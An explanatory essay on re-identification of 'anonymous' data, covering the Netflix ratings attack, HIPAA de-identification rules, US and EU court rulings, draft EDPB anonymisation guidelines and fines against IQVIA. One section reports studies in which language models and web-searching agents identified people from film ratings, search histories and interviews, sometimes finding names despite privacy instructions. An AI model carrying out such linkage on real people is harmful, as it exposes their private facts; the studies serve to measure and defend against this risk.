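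The user described in the paper had chosen to share some opinions on IMDb, and the Netflix record added others, including ratings of *Fahrenheit 9/11*, *The Gospel of John* and two works with gay themes. The preprint includes speculation about his politics and religion, and about whether his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, was related to his size. The published version drops the remark about his size and warns against drawing conclusions from film preferences alone. This caution was wise because a correct match would show his ratings but not the reasons for them. The published version argues that he, not Netflix, should decide whether to make such ratings public.

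A match can also do damage later. If a subscriber whose record has been identified opens a new account elsewhere under an invented name and discusses the same films there, anyone with the Netflix file may be able to connect the new account to her. In March 2010, Netflix settled a lawsuit and cancelled its plans for another contest, according to headlines collected in Narayanan's *De-anonymization*, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

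### Linkage by language models

For the Netflix attack, two researchers had to design a score and choose its settings by trial and error. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether a language model could do the matching with general instructions to compare films, star ratings and dates. They gave the models groups of 1,000 Netflix subscribers and a few altered ratings from one subscriber in each group. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79.2 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did so 53.3 per cent of the time. The 2008 method was right 56.0 per cent of the time, or 60.2 per cent when it allowed a wider error in the dates. With eight ratings the difference was small, with GPT-5 at 99.0 per cent and the 2008 method at 98.3 or 98.8 per cent, depending on the date error allowed.

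Models make a bigger difference where there is no table to match. Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching model 40 search histories from the AOL release. They chose histories with repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded those in which people searched for their own names. For ten of the histories, the model proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence, though apparently no one contacted those people to confirm.

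Lermen and colleagues did the same matching on a larger scale, with accounts whose owners post under invented names. A language model first summarises what a person's posts reveal. A search then shortlists accounts with similar summaries, and a model picks one or none. The researchers use a confidence score to decide whether to accept the match, much as the Netflix attack used eccentricity. They did not release their code.

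They report two numbers for each test. Precision is the share of accepted matches that are right, and recall is the share of findable people whom the attack correctly matches. (This statistical recall has nothing to do with a model's recall of its training data.) Their best result was 68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision, while the best method without a language model had almost zero recall at that precision.

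One test used people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 accounts. At 90 per cent precision, the attack found the right account for roughly 55 per cent of the profiles. With only 1,000 candidate accounts, it found 68.3 per cent. An adapted version of the Netflix method, searching the full set of accounts, found 0.1 per cent.

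That last figure understates how well the old method works. It was built for ratings and dates, but here it was given 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages. Ko and colleagues found that on real Netflix ratings it still does nearly as well as a language model once it has a few films to match. Language models improve on it mostly because they can use ordinary writing, which the Netflix attack could not process.

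Lermen and colleagues got much weaker results in their own film test. They took 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit, separated each person's posts in the main film forum from those in smaller ones, and tried to match the two halves. At 90 per cent precision, they correctly matched only 8.5 per cent of people. Nearly half had mentioned just one film in both halves, and a model had to guess most of the star ratings from the tone of comments. Among people who had mentioned ten or more films in both halves, the figure rose to 48.1 per cent.

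The people in the LinkedIn test had not hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than someone who is trying to hide. Everyone in the main tests also had a match. In practice many targets won't, and false matches will be more common. Suppose an attack correctly identifies half of the targets who have a match, and names a stranger for one in every hundred who don't. If only one target in a hundred has a match, about two-thirds of the names it gives will be wrong.

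Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a cautious attack would find about 9 per cent of those who did, with 90 per cent of its identifications correct. This is the least reliable estimate in the paper. To be that accurate, the attack could name someone for only about one in a million of the targets who have no match, and the researchers tested 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low.

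They also let a model search the web for the people behind 33 anonymised interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published. The model named eleven, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not be certain. Wen and Li (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *AgentDoxx* by having a model write 822 fictional interviews based on facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They knew who each interview was based on, so they could check every answer. The best models identified 47 to 48 per cent. These people all had a public presence online, so little can be inferred from this figure about the average person.

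Removing names from the interviews did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the interviewee. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85.3 per cent of them, because a job described alongside a project and a period of time can be as distinctive as a list of films. Telling the models to respect privacy cut the average success rate from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name by searching.

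*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a study published on 1 December 2026 in which researchers had an AI system compile files on about 140 volunteers. The 89 volunteers who read their own files in full rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. One volunteer said the system had correctly worked out an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships.

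Some models can identify people without looking anything up. When Wen and Li switched off web search, three models with downloadable weights still identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the interviewees. The models' only auxiliary data were what they had retained from training. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68 per cent of a set of peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers. The models also did well on private collections whose authorship had never been public, so they can't simply have memorised who wrote each text.

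## Does releasing re-identifiable data count as disclosing it?

Netflix published its ratings file in October 2006, and the two strong matches with IMDb users came later. If Netflix disclosed those users' ratings, it did so either on the day of the release, when anyone could have gone looking for them, or only once somebody had found them. The argument for the earlier date runs as follows:

1. The file contains facts about a particular person.
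2. Outsiders have, or can get, data that tie those facts to that person.
3. They can make the tie at a cost that somebody would be willing to bear.
4. So the publisher has disclosed the facts, whether or not anyone has made the tie.

Releasing re-identifiable data counts as disclosing it only if putting a fact where others can work it out is a way of disclosing it. Someone who rejects that premise could accept that a match was possible and easy, and still say that Netflix had only made a disclosure possible. The premise is sometimes plainly right. A hospital that printed its patients' names and diagnoses in Morse code would have disclosed them, even if no reader had decoded the page. It would not have disclosed them by publishing an encrypted file and keeping the key. A file without names falls somewhere in between, and how close it comes to the Morse code depends on what information outsiders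 have and how hard they must work to identify people.

American regulators already penalise the exposure of records that still have names on them, whether or not anyone misuses them. In *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, Yakowitz (2011) mentions a Massachusetts hospital that agreed to pay a million dollars because an employee on the subway lost the records of 192 patients, many of whom had HIV or AIDS.

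### Whose facts are in a nameless record?

In 2004 two federal judges disagreed about whether a medical record without a name is still private. The US government wanted about 45 records of late-term abortions from a Chicago hospital. One of the hospital's doctors was challenging a federal ban on one method of abortion, and the government hoped to use the records against his testimony. The government agreed that the hospital could first remove everything that identified the patients.

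Posner (2004) wrote the appeals court's opinion in favour of the hospital in *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft*. He wrote that some of the women would fear that acquaintances, or "skillful 'Googlers'", might recognise them from their medical and sexual histories. He also found an invasion of privacy even if nobody could ever identify them. As an analogy, he imagined that someone posted nude pictures of a woman online without her consent or her name, and that only strangers in another country ever saw them. He thought she would still feel that her privacy had been violated.

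Judge Manion, dissenting on this point, replied that HIPAA protects only records that can identify someone. He thought the records would reveal nothing private once the hospital had removed the identifying details, and that a court order would keep them from the public in any case.

Manion was right that HIPAA did not protect the redacted records, and the majority did not rest its decision on HIPAA. But the facts in a record are still about the patient after the hospital deletes her name. The diagnosis in Joan Fisk's record is still hers, so someone with the running club's roster could learn it.

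Posner's example of the nude pictures is harder to fit into the argument. A stranger who reads an unnamed record learns nothing about any particular person, so the woman may have suffered an invasion of privacy without any disclosure in the usual sense. As a general rule, his view would also count against every study in which researchers read unnamed case notes without the patients' consent. Posner did not need to go that far, because the ruling weighed the women's distress against the value of the records as evidence, and the government's lawyer could not explain what he hoped to find in them. The Department of Justice pointed out that two other federal judges had on the same day approved the use of such records at trial.

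However, a publisher can change the data so much that a row no longer describes anyone. The US Census Bureau swaps values between records for this purpose. Netflix changed its data far too little for that.

### What outsiders can find

Publishers rarely know what outside information an attacker can match with their data. In *Broken Promises of Privacy*, Ohm (2010) urges regulators to assume, as computer scientists do, that an attacker may find any missing piece of it. Ohm's example is a craze of early 2009, when Facebook users posted lists of "25 random things about me", revealing facts that even their friends had not known.

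Re-identification undermines many privacy laws because, as Ohm observes, nearly every privacy statute exempts anonymised data. Legislators had tried to separate "personally identifiable information" from other data, but few people would have counted film ratings as identifiable before the Netflix study. If any field can identify someone when combined with the right outside data, a list of identifying fields will always be out of date. Ohm concludes that lawmakers should abandon the distinction and ask instead who will receive the data, what motives they might have and how far to trust them.

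Yakowitz answers that American statutes have always covered more than the items they list. The federal law on school records, for instance, also covers any combination of facts that would let "a reasonable person in the school community" identify a student with reasonable certainty. Yakowitz also wants to count only what a release adds to the information an attacker already had. The customers suing in *Doe v. Netflix* (2009) claimed that film choices could reveal struggles with "domestic violence, adultery, alcoholism, or substance abuse". Yakowitz thinks anyone inclined to make such guesses could have made them from the films the IMDb user had rated publicly, and complains that Narayanan and Shmatikov never identified those films.

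That is a fair criticism of the Netflix evidence, but it applies much less to a hospital file, because a running club's roster contains no diagnoses.

Ohm's larger fear is that matches accumulate. Each match helps the attacker make the next, until someone can assemble a "database of ruin" holding at least one damaging fact about almost everybody. Yakowitz replies that data with names attached are accumulating faster, and quotes a marketing catalogue that offers to select people "by their ailments & medications". Narayanan and Shmatikov partly agree. In 2019 they described a booming trade in joining different companies' data, and most of this joining needs no sophisticated attack. Companies often label their "anonymous" records with a scrambled version of a customer's email address. If two companies scramble the address in the same way, they get the same label and can use it to match their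 records.

### How much effort is too much

In 1997 the *Southern Illinoisan* asked the Illinois health department for the ZIP code and date of diagnosis of each neuroblastoma case since 1985. The newspaper wanted to know whether cases of this rare childhood cancer clustered in particular places. The department refused because state law kept confidential "any group of facts that tends to lead to the identity" of a patient.

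The department asked Latanya Sweeney to find out whether these facts did. She used an ordinary laptop, a spreadsheet program and about $2,000 worth of data that anyone could buy or request. She correctly named 18 of 20 patients, and for each of the other two she gave two names, one of which was correct. The trial judge sealed her account of the method, fearing it would serve as an "instruction book".

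Even so, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper in 2006. It decided that the test was whether the general public could use the information to identify patients. Sweeney had testified that anyone with basic computer skills could do what she did, but the judges didn't believe it. At one stage she had searched for a medical factor that was far too common, noticed the mistake and chose a better one, and they took this as a sign of expertise. A lower court had asked whether two people in Illinois or two thousand could repeat her work, and the department had offered no evidence either way.

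The court had reason to set the bar there, because the law on public records favours openness and the department had to justify its refusal. But what the general public can do is an odd measure of secrecy, because an expert who identifies a sick child can tell everyone else the name. It also changes with the tools people have. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, a language model given only general instructions did the Netflix matching about as well as the specialists' own method, or better.

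Yakowitz defends the ruling on different grounds, arguing that the cancer registry added little. On this account, Sweeney found her candidates mostly in data she had bought, and used the registry to narrow down the ZIP codes and check her answers. Sweeney's testimony suggests that the registry added more. She called it the "gold standard" and said she could not have named patients as confidently without it. Confirming a suspicion that a neighbour's child has cancer gives a person new information.

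The judges also relied on an order forbidding the newspaper to identify anyone on the list. They said the order would ensure confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that ordinary readers couldn't identify the patients. In practice, the order may have protected the families more than readers' lack of expertise did.

Whether re-identification is worth the effort also depends on what else an attacker could do with the same time and money. In 2011 Yakowitz knew of only one re-identification that wasn't done to demonstrate the risk. Journalists had matched court filings to a database of disciplined doctors that didn't include their names. By then, hackers had broken into a Virginia database of eight million prescription records and demanded a ransom of $10 million. A thief who can steal records with the names still on them has little reason to learn the algorithm used to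 re-identify Netflix users.

The count of known attacks is out of date, because the 2023 NIST guide describes journalists, activists and criminals re-identifying people in commercial location data. It was never a very good measure, because a job applicant will probably never hear that a prospective employer found her hospital record. And an ex-husband who wants one particular record has no use for eight million others. Still, Yakowitz is right that a publisher should compare this danger with others, and that a research file without names is a poor target for most thieves.

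### HIPAA's two routes

American health law does not treat every release of data that could be matched to a patient as a disclosure. The HIPAA Privacy Rule stops protecting a record when it does not name the patient and there is "no reasonable basis to believe" that someone could use it to identify the patient. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) sets out two ways a hospital can meet that standard.

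Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and photographs of the face. It must delete every place smaller than a state, but may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also reduce dates to the year and put patients aged 90 or over into a single group. Finally, the hospital must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Rijo gives the example of a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease. The clinic would fail this last condition even after removing all 18 kinds of identifier.

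Joan Fisk's row would then read "female, born 1983, ZIP code 606, depression." The running club's roster is no longer much use, because thousands of women born in 1983 live in Chicago. But she is still the only woman born that year among the hospital's five patients, so a colleague who knows she was treated there can find her row. Unlike *k*-anonymity, Safe Harbor does not set a minimum number of matching records.

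The other route is expert determination, in which a qualified statistician examines the file and documents that the risk of re-identification is "very small". This costs more, but the file may keep details that researchers need, such as exact dates, if the expert finds them safe. Weld's insurance records would fail Safe Harbor because they include his birth date and five-digit ZIP code, and an expert would be very unlikely to approve them for public sale.

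HIPAA allows a third kind of release, the limited data set, which can keep full birth dates and counties. The recipient has to sign an agreement restricting how the data is used, and these agreements often forbid trying to identify patients.

### What a low average hides

Estimates of the risk that remains under Safe Harbor are low. Sweeney has put it at 0.04 per cent of the population. A federal test on about 15,000 records confirmed two matches, a rate of 0.013 per cent. Benitez and Malin, in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (2010), estimated between 0.01 and 0.25 per cent, depending on the state. For limited data sets, their range was 10 to 60 per cent. Barth-Jones says that HIPAA has reduced the risk by a factor of thousands. These figures roughly support him, since Golle's 63 per cent is about 1,600 times Sweeney's estimate and nearly 5,000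 times the rate in the federal test.

The state figures are easy to misread. Benitez and Malin's summary presents them as the share of people who are unique, but their detailed results show that they are expected numbers of correct matches, most of them lucky guesses. The attacker in their calculation knows the name, year of birth, sex and race of everyone in the state. Suppose ten people share the same year, sex and race, and all ten are in the file. If the attacker deals out the ten names among the ten records at random, each name has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the right record, so on average one is correct:

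10 × 1/10 = 1.

A group of a thousand also yields one correct match on average (1,000 × 1/1,000). So the expected total is the number of different combinations that occur in the state. With about a hundred ages, two sexes and the census's seven racial categories, that is at most about 1,400. Benitez and Malin's totals are 1,431 for North Carolina and 1,386 for South Carolina, although North Carolina had twice as many people. The percentages vary between states mostly because 1,300 or 1,400 matches are a larger share of a small population. They are 0.21 per cent in Alaska and about 0.01 per cent in Texas.

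An attacker could not tell most of these correct guesses from the wrong ones. The people in real danger are those whose combination of details is unique. Benitez and Malin estimate that they make up 0.0003 per cent of Ohio's population, which is 30 or 40 people. An attacker with a complete list of residents could name every one of them who was in the file. No such list exists, and the next best thing is a voter list. Matching Safe Harbor records with voter lists would cost nothing in some states and as much as $17,000 per correct match in West Virginia.

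Although the average risk is 0.01 per cent, a few dozen Ohioans run a large risk and nearly all the others run almost none. The publisher can often work out who these few dozen are likely to be, for instance a very old man from a small ethnic group, and should then make their rows less specific or delete them before releasing the file, even though the average is low.

The averages also leave out attackers who know more than demographics. Yoo and colleagues, for example, used news stories, and their match rates at the HIPAA standard were 3.2 per cent in Maine and 10.6 per cent in Vermont. Those rates apply only to people in the news, but they are a better guide than 0.04 per cent for anyone whose employer or relatives know roughly when and why they went to hospital.

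A low average risk does not help a person whose record has been matched. It may still justify the release, just as a small risk of side effects can justify a vaccination programme. Yakowitz compares sharing one's data to vaccination, and in both cases people who opt out avoid a small risk while still benefiting from others' participation. But the United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines. Yakowitz would protect publishers from privacy lawsuits if they had followed basic rules, which would leave a matched patient with no claim against the organisation that released the record.

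### Who has to prove it

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when nobody knows how likely a match is. Narayanan and Shmatikov want whoever holds the data to show that nobody can link the records to individuals. In the Illinois case, the health department had to show that the public could link them. Sweeney's 18 correct names out of 20 were not enough to stop that release, though one correct name would have been enough under Narayanan and Shmatikov's rule.

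Narayanan and Shmatikov's rule is very hard to meet, because to prove that no link is possible, a hospital would have to know every piece of outside data that exists now or will exist later. Since it can't know this, they favour mathematical guarantees such as differential privacy, which hold whatever an attacker knows. They would keep ordinary de-identification for more modest purposes, such as reducing the temptation for a company's own staff to look up people they know.

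A mathematical guarantee of privacy can also be nearly worthless. The strength of differential privacy depends on a number, ε, and the privacy risk grows in proportion to *e*^ε. Scholars usually consider an ε of about 1 acceptable, but Apple was found to be using 16 per day. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this "differential privacy theater", and by their measure the risk was *e*¹⁵, or more than three million, times as great as with an ε of 1.

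Yakowitz objects to strict rules mainly because research would be lost. A British journal once published a study claiming that women who ate breakfast cereal were more likely to conceive boys. The claim did not hold up when other researchers obtained the data. Public files have also helped expose housing discrimination. The Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data* (2011) quotes a warning from Yakowitz and Barth-Jones that dropping the legal distinction between anonymised and identifiable health data would be "nothing short of disastrous" for medical research.

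Ohm accepts this tradeoff, writing that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". Yakowitz's counterexample is a table listing only each customer's sex and the drugs they bought. It could show whether women buy medicines in proportion to how often doctors diagnose them, and nobody could identify a customer from their sex alone. This works because the question is narrow. Yakowitz elsewhere counts the chance to ask questions nobody has thought of yet among the great benefits of open data, but researchers need many more columns for that, and more columns make people easier to identify.

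Yakowitz would therefore leave publishers alone if they removed direct identifiers and then either checked that no small group stood out or released a random sample that hid who was included. Anyone who re-identified a person for an improper purpose would face criminal penalties, though these deter only people who expect to be caught. On Yakowitz's view, the person who attaches the name discloses the facts. That seems right when someone defeats a careful release with great effort, but wrong for the commission that sold Weld's birth date and ZIP code alongside his diagnoses, because it left an attacker little to do.

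California divides the responsibility between a business and the recipients of its data. According to Rijo, a business there can treat data as de-identified only if nobody could reasonably use them to infer anything about a particular consumer. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the data from being linked to a person or household, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same conditions. These duties are of little use for a file that anyone can download, because the publisher can't make a contract with every recipient.

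### When nobody has made the match

American courts have been reluctant to treat the release itself as the injury. *Doe v. Netflix* might have tested the question, but the case settled. Netflix's planned second contest would have included subscribers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes, adding the weaknesses of the Massachusetts insurance records to those of the film ratings. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, raised concerns about the plan. Its staff closed their inquiry by letter after Netflix dropped the contest, so neither a judge nor a regulator ruled on whether the first release had disclosed anything.

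*Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) came closer. The University of Chicago's hospital had given Google several years of patient records, with treatment dates but without names, for research on predicting patients' health. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, argued that Google could identify him by combining the records with what it already knew about its users, such as where their phones had been. Google's agreement with the university forbade this, and Dinerstein did not claim that Google had done it.

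The appeals court that decided the Northwestern case nearly twenty years earlier ruled that Dinerstein could not sue. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or face one imminently, and the mere ability to identify him was neither. The two decisions are compatible because Posner was deciding whether to enforce a subpoena, not whether a patient could claim damages. The later court did not rule that the hospital had disclosed nothing. But to sue, a patient in Dinerstein's position would need evidence that someone had identified the record or was about to, and usually only the company holding the record would know.

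## The European test: means reasonably likely to be used

In the European Union, Dinerstein could have complained to a regulator without evidence that anyone had identified his record. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis for using or publishing such data, and regulators can fine it for not having one. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which relate to no identifiable person.

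The test for "identifiable" is in Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law. A person is identifiable if the data holder or someone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology.

This is close to the third step in the argument that a release is a disclosure: outsiders can link the facts to a person with time and money somebody would be willing to spend. The GDPR does not require the fourth step, because it regulates the data before anyone has learned anything from them. It also doesn't make every release of personal data unlawful. Employers publish staff directories, for example.

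### Three rulings on who can identify whom

In *Breyer* (2016), the politician Patrick Breyer objected to German government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. Only a visitor's internet provider knew whose address it was. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the addresses could still be personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the visitor's name, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. But a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it, or if it would require so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

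*OC v Commission* (2024) was about a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office on alleged fraud by a Greek scientist. The office didn't name her, but it gave details such as her father's occupation and the size of her grant, and a journalist worked out who she was. The Court ruled that the release contained personal data. The release had to be judged with its likely readers in mind, including investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person. The Illinois Supreme Court had asked only what the general public could do with the cancer registry. Under the European approach, the judges would have had to consider the skills of the newspaper requesting it.

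*EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, dealt with coded data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a code and keeping the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, said the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

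The Court rejected the supervisor's view that coded data are always personal. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, such data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to find out who had written them. They were still personal data for the SRB, which had to tell people about recipients when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify the writers.

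Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach. If a hospital sends Joan Fisk's diagnosis to an independent laboratory under a random code, the record is personal data for the hospital, which can look up the code, but may be anonymous for the laboratory.

### What counts as a likely means

The most detailed account of the test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, adopted on 7 July 2026. According to the board, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them to anyone watching the street's cameras.

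The chance of identification has to be insignificant but need not be zero, and the Court has not set a numerical threshold. Holders have to consider how detailed the data are, who can get access, what outside information exists, what it would cost to obtain, and what technology is available or foreseeable. They must also consider whether people could re-identify someone by working together. For example, a business partner that lacks the skill to do so could hire a firm that has it. The board expects AI agents to cut the time and cost further, which fits what Ko and Lermen and their colleagues found.

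The possible attackers include rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, though not all are relevant in every case. The board warns holders against assuming that none of them would be interested. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and someone may identify a person by accident or because an outside authority forces them to. This weakens Yakowitz's argument that hardly anyone re-identifies people except to demonstrate the risk. But the board still gives motive some weight, because it says holders should consider whether the identified data would be valuable enough to justify the effort.

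A legal ban counts for more than a contractual one. The board assumes that people generally obey the law, unless there is evidence of a real risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. A contract binds only those who sign it, and they can change or ignore it, so it can support technical protections but can't replace them. Google's promise to the University of Chicago not to identify patients would not by itself have made Dinerstein's record anonymous in Europe. Nor would the agreements that accompany HIPAA's limited data sets be enough to make those data sets anonymous there.

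The European test is also stricter than HIPAA about averaging risk across people. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. The 30 or 40 Ohioans who are unique even after Safe Harbor could therefore make a whole file personal data, unless the publisher removed or blurred their rows. But if an attacker gets one employee's salary right and can't tell which guess is correct, the board does not count that as identification. Most of the matches in Benitez and Malin's state totals are guesses of this kind.

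### Three criteria for a supposedly anonymous file

The board proposes three technical checks, which update a set from 2014.

A file meets No Record Isolation if no combination of values is unique to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the board's example of five patient records, which fail the test because every row is different. The invented hospital table fails for the same reason.

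No Linkage means that no one could match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. In the board's example, a shop removes customers' names from its board game sales records, but customers have listed the games they own on a public website. The board cites Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix paper to warn that errors in the data may not prevent a match.

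No Inference is the hardest to apply. It fails if someone can draw a conclusion about an identifiable person that depends on that person's own data and could affect their rights or interests. The board suggests a test for this dependence. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without one person's records, and *A* the process that produces the anonymised version. If *A*(*D′*) supports the same conclusion about that person as *A*(*D*), the conclusion comes from facts about the population, as when a smoker's friends infer his cancer risk from a study of lung cancer. If only *A*(*D*) supports it, the anonymised version has revealed something from that person's own records. Differential privacy and the narrower rule that Garfinkel and colleagues offer rest on the same comparison.

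Totals can fail this check too. Suppose a company reports that it pays its engineers a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone who has both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The 2-anonymous hospital table also fails, because it still reveals Carl Benson's diagnosis.

The board also applies No Inference to AI models. It treats a model as data condensed into correlations, and says that a user might prompt the model with what they already know about a person to get new information. If the answer depends on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests, the model fails the check. A model that outputs that a chef probably owns good knives would pass, since it could produce that answer without having been trained on anything about that chef. Whether failing makes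 the weights personal data needs further analysis, and the board refers to its 2024 opinion on AI models.

A file that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous, but a file that fails one may still be anonymous. PPC Land describes a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions, where nearly every set of answers is unique but nothing connects any set to a person. That file fails the No Record Isolation criterion but can still be anonymous.

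Holders can run the checks in two ways. Under the simplified approach, they ignore differences between possible attackers and ask whether anyone could re-identify the data. This can lead them to treat anonymous data as personal, which is safe but may be unnecessary. Under the contextual approach, they look at each likely recipient's actual resources. This follows the law more closely, but a holder may overlook someone. The board suggests holders may want to start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if a problem appears.

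One of the board's examples shows how much the contextual approach depends on guesses about recipients. A research institute holds a table from which anyone could learn a patient's diagnosis if they knew the patient's sex, year of birth and rough postcode, and knew that the patient was included. The institute accepts that the table might leak, but leaves the patients' friends and relatives out of its assessment because it thinks a leak is extremely unlikely to reach them. That may be reasonable for a well-guarded file, but it would be a poor assumption about a file that criminals had posted online, where an ex-husband could search for it.

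Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls the framework more structured and practical, though still cautious. The July text is still a draft. The EDPB took comments on it until 30 October 2026, and its topic page, *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*, lists the consultation as closed.

### The hospital file and the film ratings

The GDPR did not apply to the Massachusetts insurance commission or to Netflix's American customers, but both datasets are useful for trying out the test.

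The relevant recipients of the commission's file are the researchers and companies that got copies, and anyone they might pass it to. The commission had its own records of who the patients were, so for it the data were personal from the start. The recipients' copies had no names, but the recipients could easily buy the Cambridge voter list. The board regards lawful access to such outside information as a means reasonably likely to be used.

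The file was personal data for everyone likely to receive it, despite Barth-Jones's objection about unregistered residents. The test requires enough confidence to treat someone differently, not certainty, and nearly all the names that Sweeney and colleagues got from voter data in the genome study were right. Journalists would also be relevant recipients in Weld's case, because he was a public figure.

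A version that met the Safe Harbor rules would be harder to classify. A research team that kept it secure might be able to treat it as anonymous. Treating a public version as anonymous would be harder to justify, because Yoo and colleagues could still match some people in the news to records that met those rules.

Netflix let anyone download its ratings, so the relevant recipients were almost everyone, including the contestants and a subscriber's friends and colleagues. People who knew her might have learned enough from conversation about the films she had watched to identify her records. Others could look up ratings on IMDb, which restricted automated copying only by contract. That would have done little to stop a determined person.

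A contestant who knew no subscribers and cared only about the prize would still have held personal data. The contestant could have used the public ratings on IMDb to identify subscribers, and having no interest in doing so is a weak defence. Holders also have to allow for foreseeable advances, and the basic idea behind the attack was decades old when Netflix released the file, even if nobody had yet published the attack itself. Even if the file had been anonymous when released, it would have become personal data once the attack was practical.

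### A fine for data called anonymous

In a decision of 23 September 2026, Italy's data protection authority applied the test to a database of about a million patients and fined IQVIA, a health-data company, €7 million. Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*, explains that about 800 family doctors had received their practice software free. In return, an add-on IQVIA had commissioned extracted patients' records and sent them to the company, which used them for studies ordered by drug makers.

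IQVIA replaced each patient's name with a code and called the result anonymous. The code stayed the same from year to year, so a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and tests accumulated under it, alongside their year of birth, sex and location. The Italian data protection authority found that this made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means, according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026).

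IQVIA had a *k*-anonymity assessment that rated the risk as low. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that the authority answered that such assessments cover only some of the attributes. Sweeney's Washington study had exploited the same gap. The authority also held that the ability to re-identify was enough, whether or not IQVIA meant to use it.

IQVIA also relied on *EDPS v SRB*, arguing that it only received coded data. The authority replied that the company had chosen the add-on, paid for the software and owned the database. A company that designs the whole flow of data can't claim to be only a recipient.

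The case is not a clean test of linkage, however, because the database directly identified about 3,370 patients, or roughly one in 300, without any second dataset. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, and the add-on had not removed them. The fine also covered failings such as inadequate security and the lack of information for patients. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

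A French case from the same year gives better evidence on coded records. In May the regulator, CNIL, fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million over two databases drawn from about 14,000 pharmacies and several thousand doctors. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) says that the company claimed after the *SRB* ruling that these data were anonymous. CNIL disagreed because of the permanent patient code, the depth of the records and the possibility of combining them with public data. It didn't rely on evidence that anyone had made a match. IQVIA had also earlier asked CNIL for permission to process the same data as personal data, which made its claim awkward.

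### Should the relative approach be written into the law?

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposed text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient had such means.

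The first of these rules is close to what the Court had already decided, and the dispute is mostly about the second. Suppose a small firm holds coded health records that it can't trace to anyone, and sells them to a data broker that can. On the board's reading of the case law, the records are personal data for the firm too, because it is selling them to someone who can identify the patients. Under the Commission's text, the firm could argue that the records are not personal data for it, because only the broker can identify the patients.

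The Commission's rule has some merit, because a firm that doesn't know who its records describe will find it hard to inform those people or answer their requests. But under the rule, data could pass through several companies, none of which would have to protect the patients until one of them identified someone. The rule is also hard to reconcile with *OC v Commission*, where the anti-fraud office was responsible for details that a journalist might use to identify someone.

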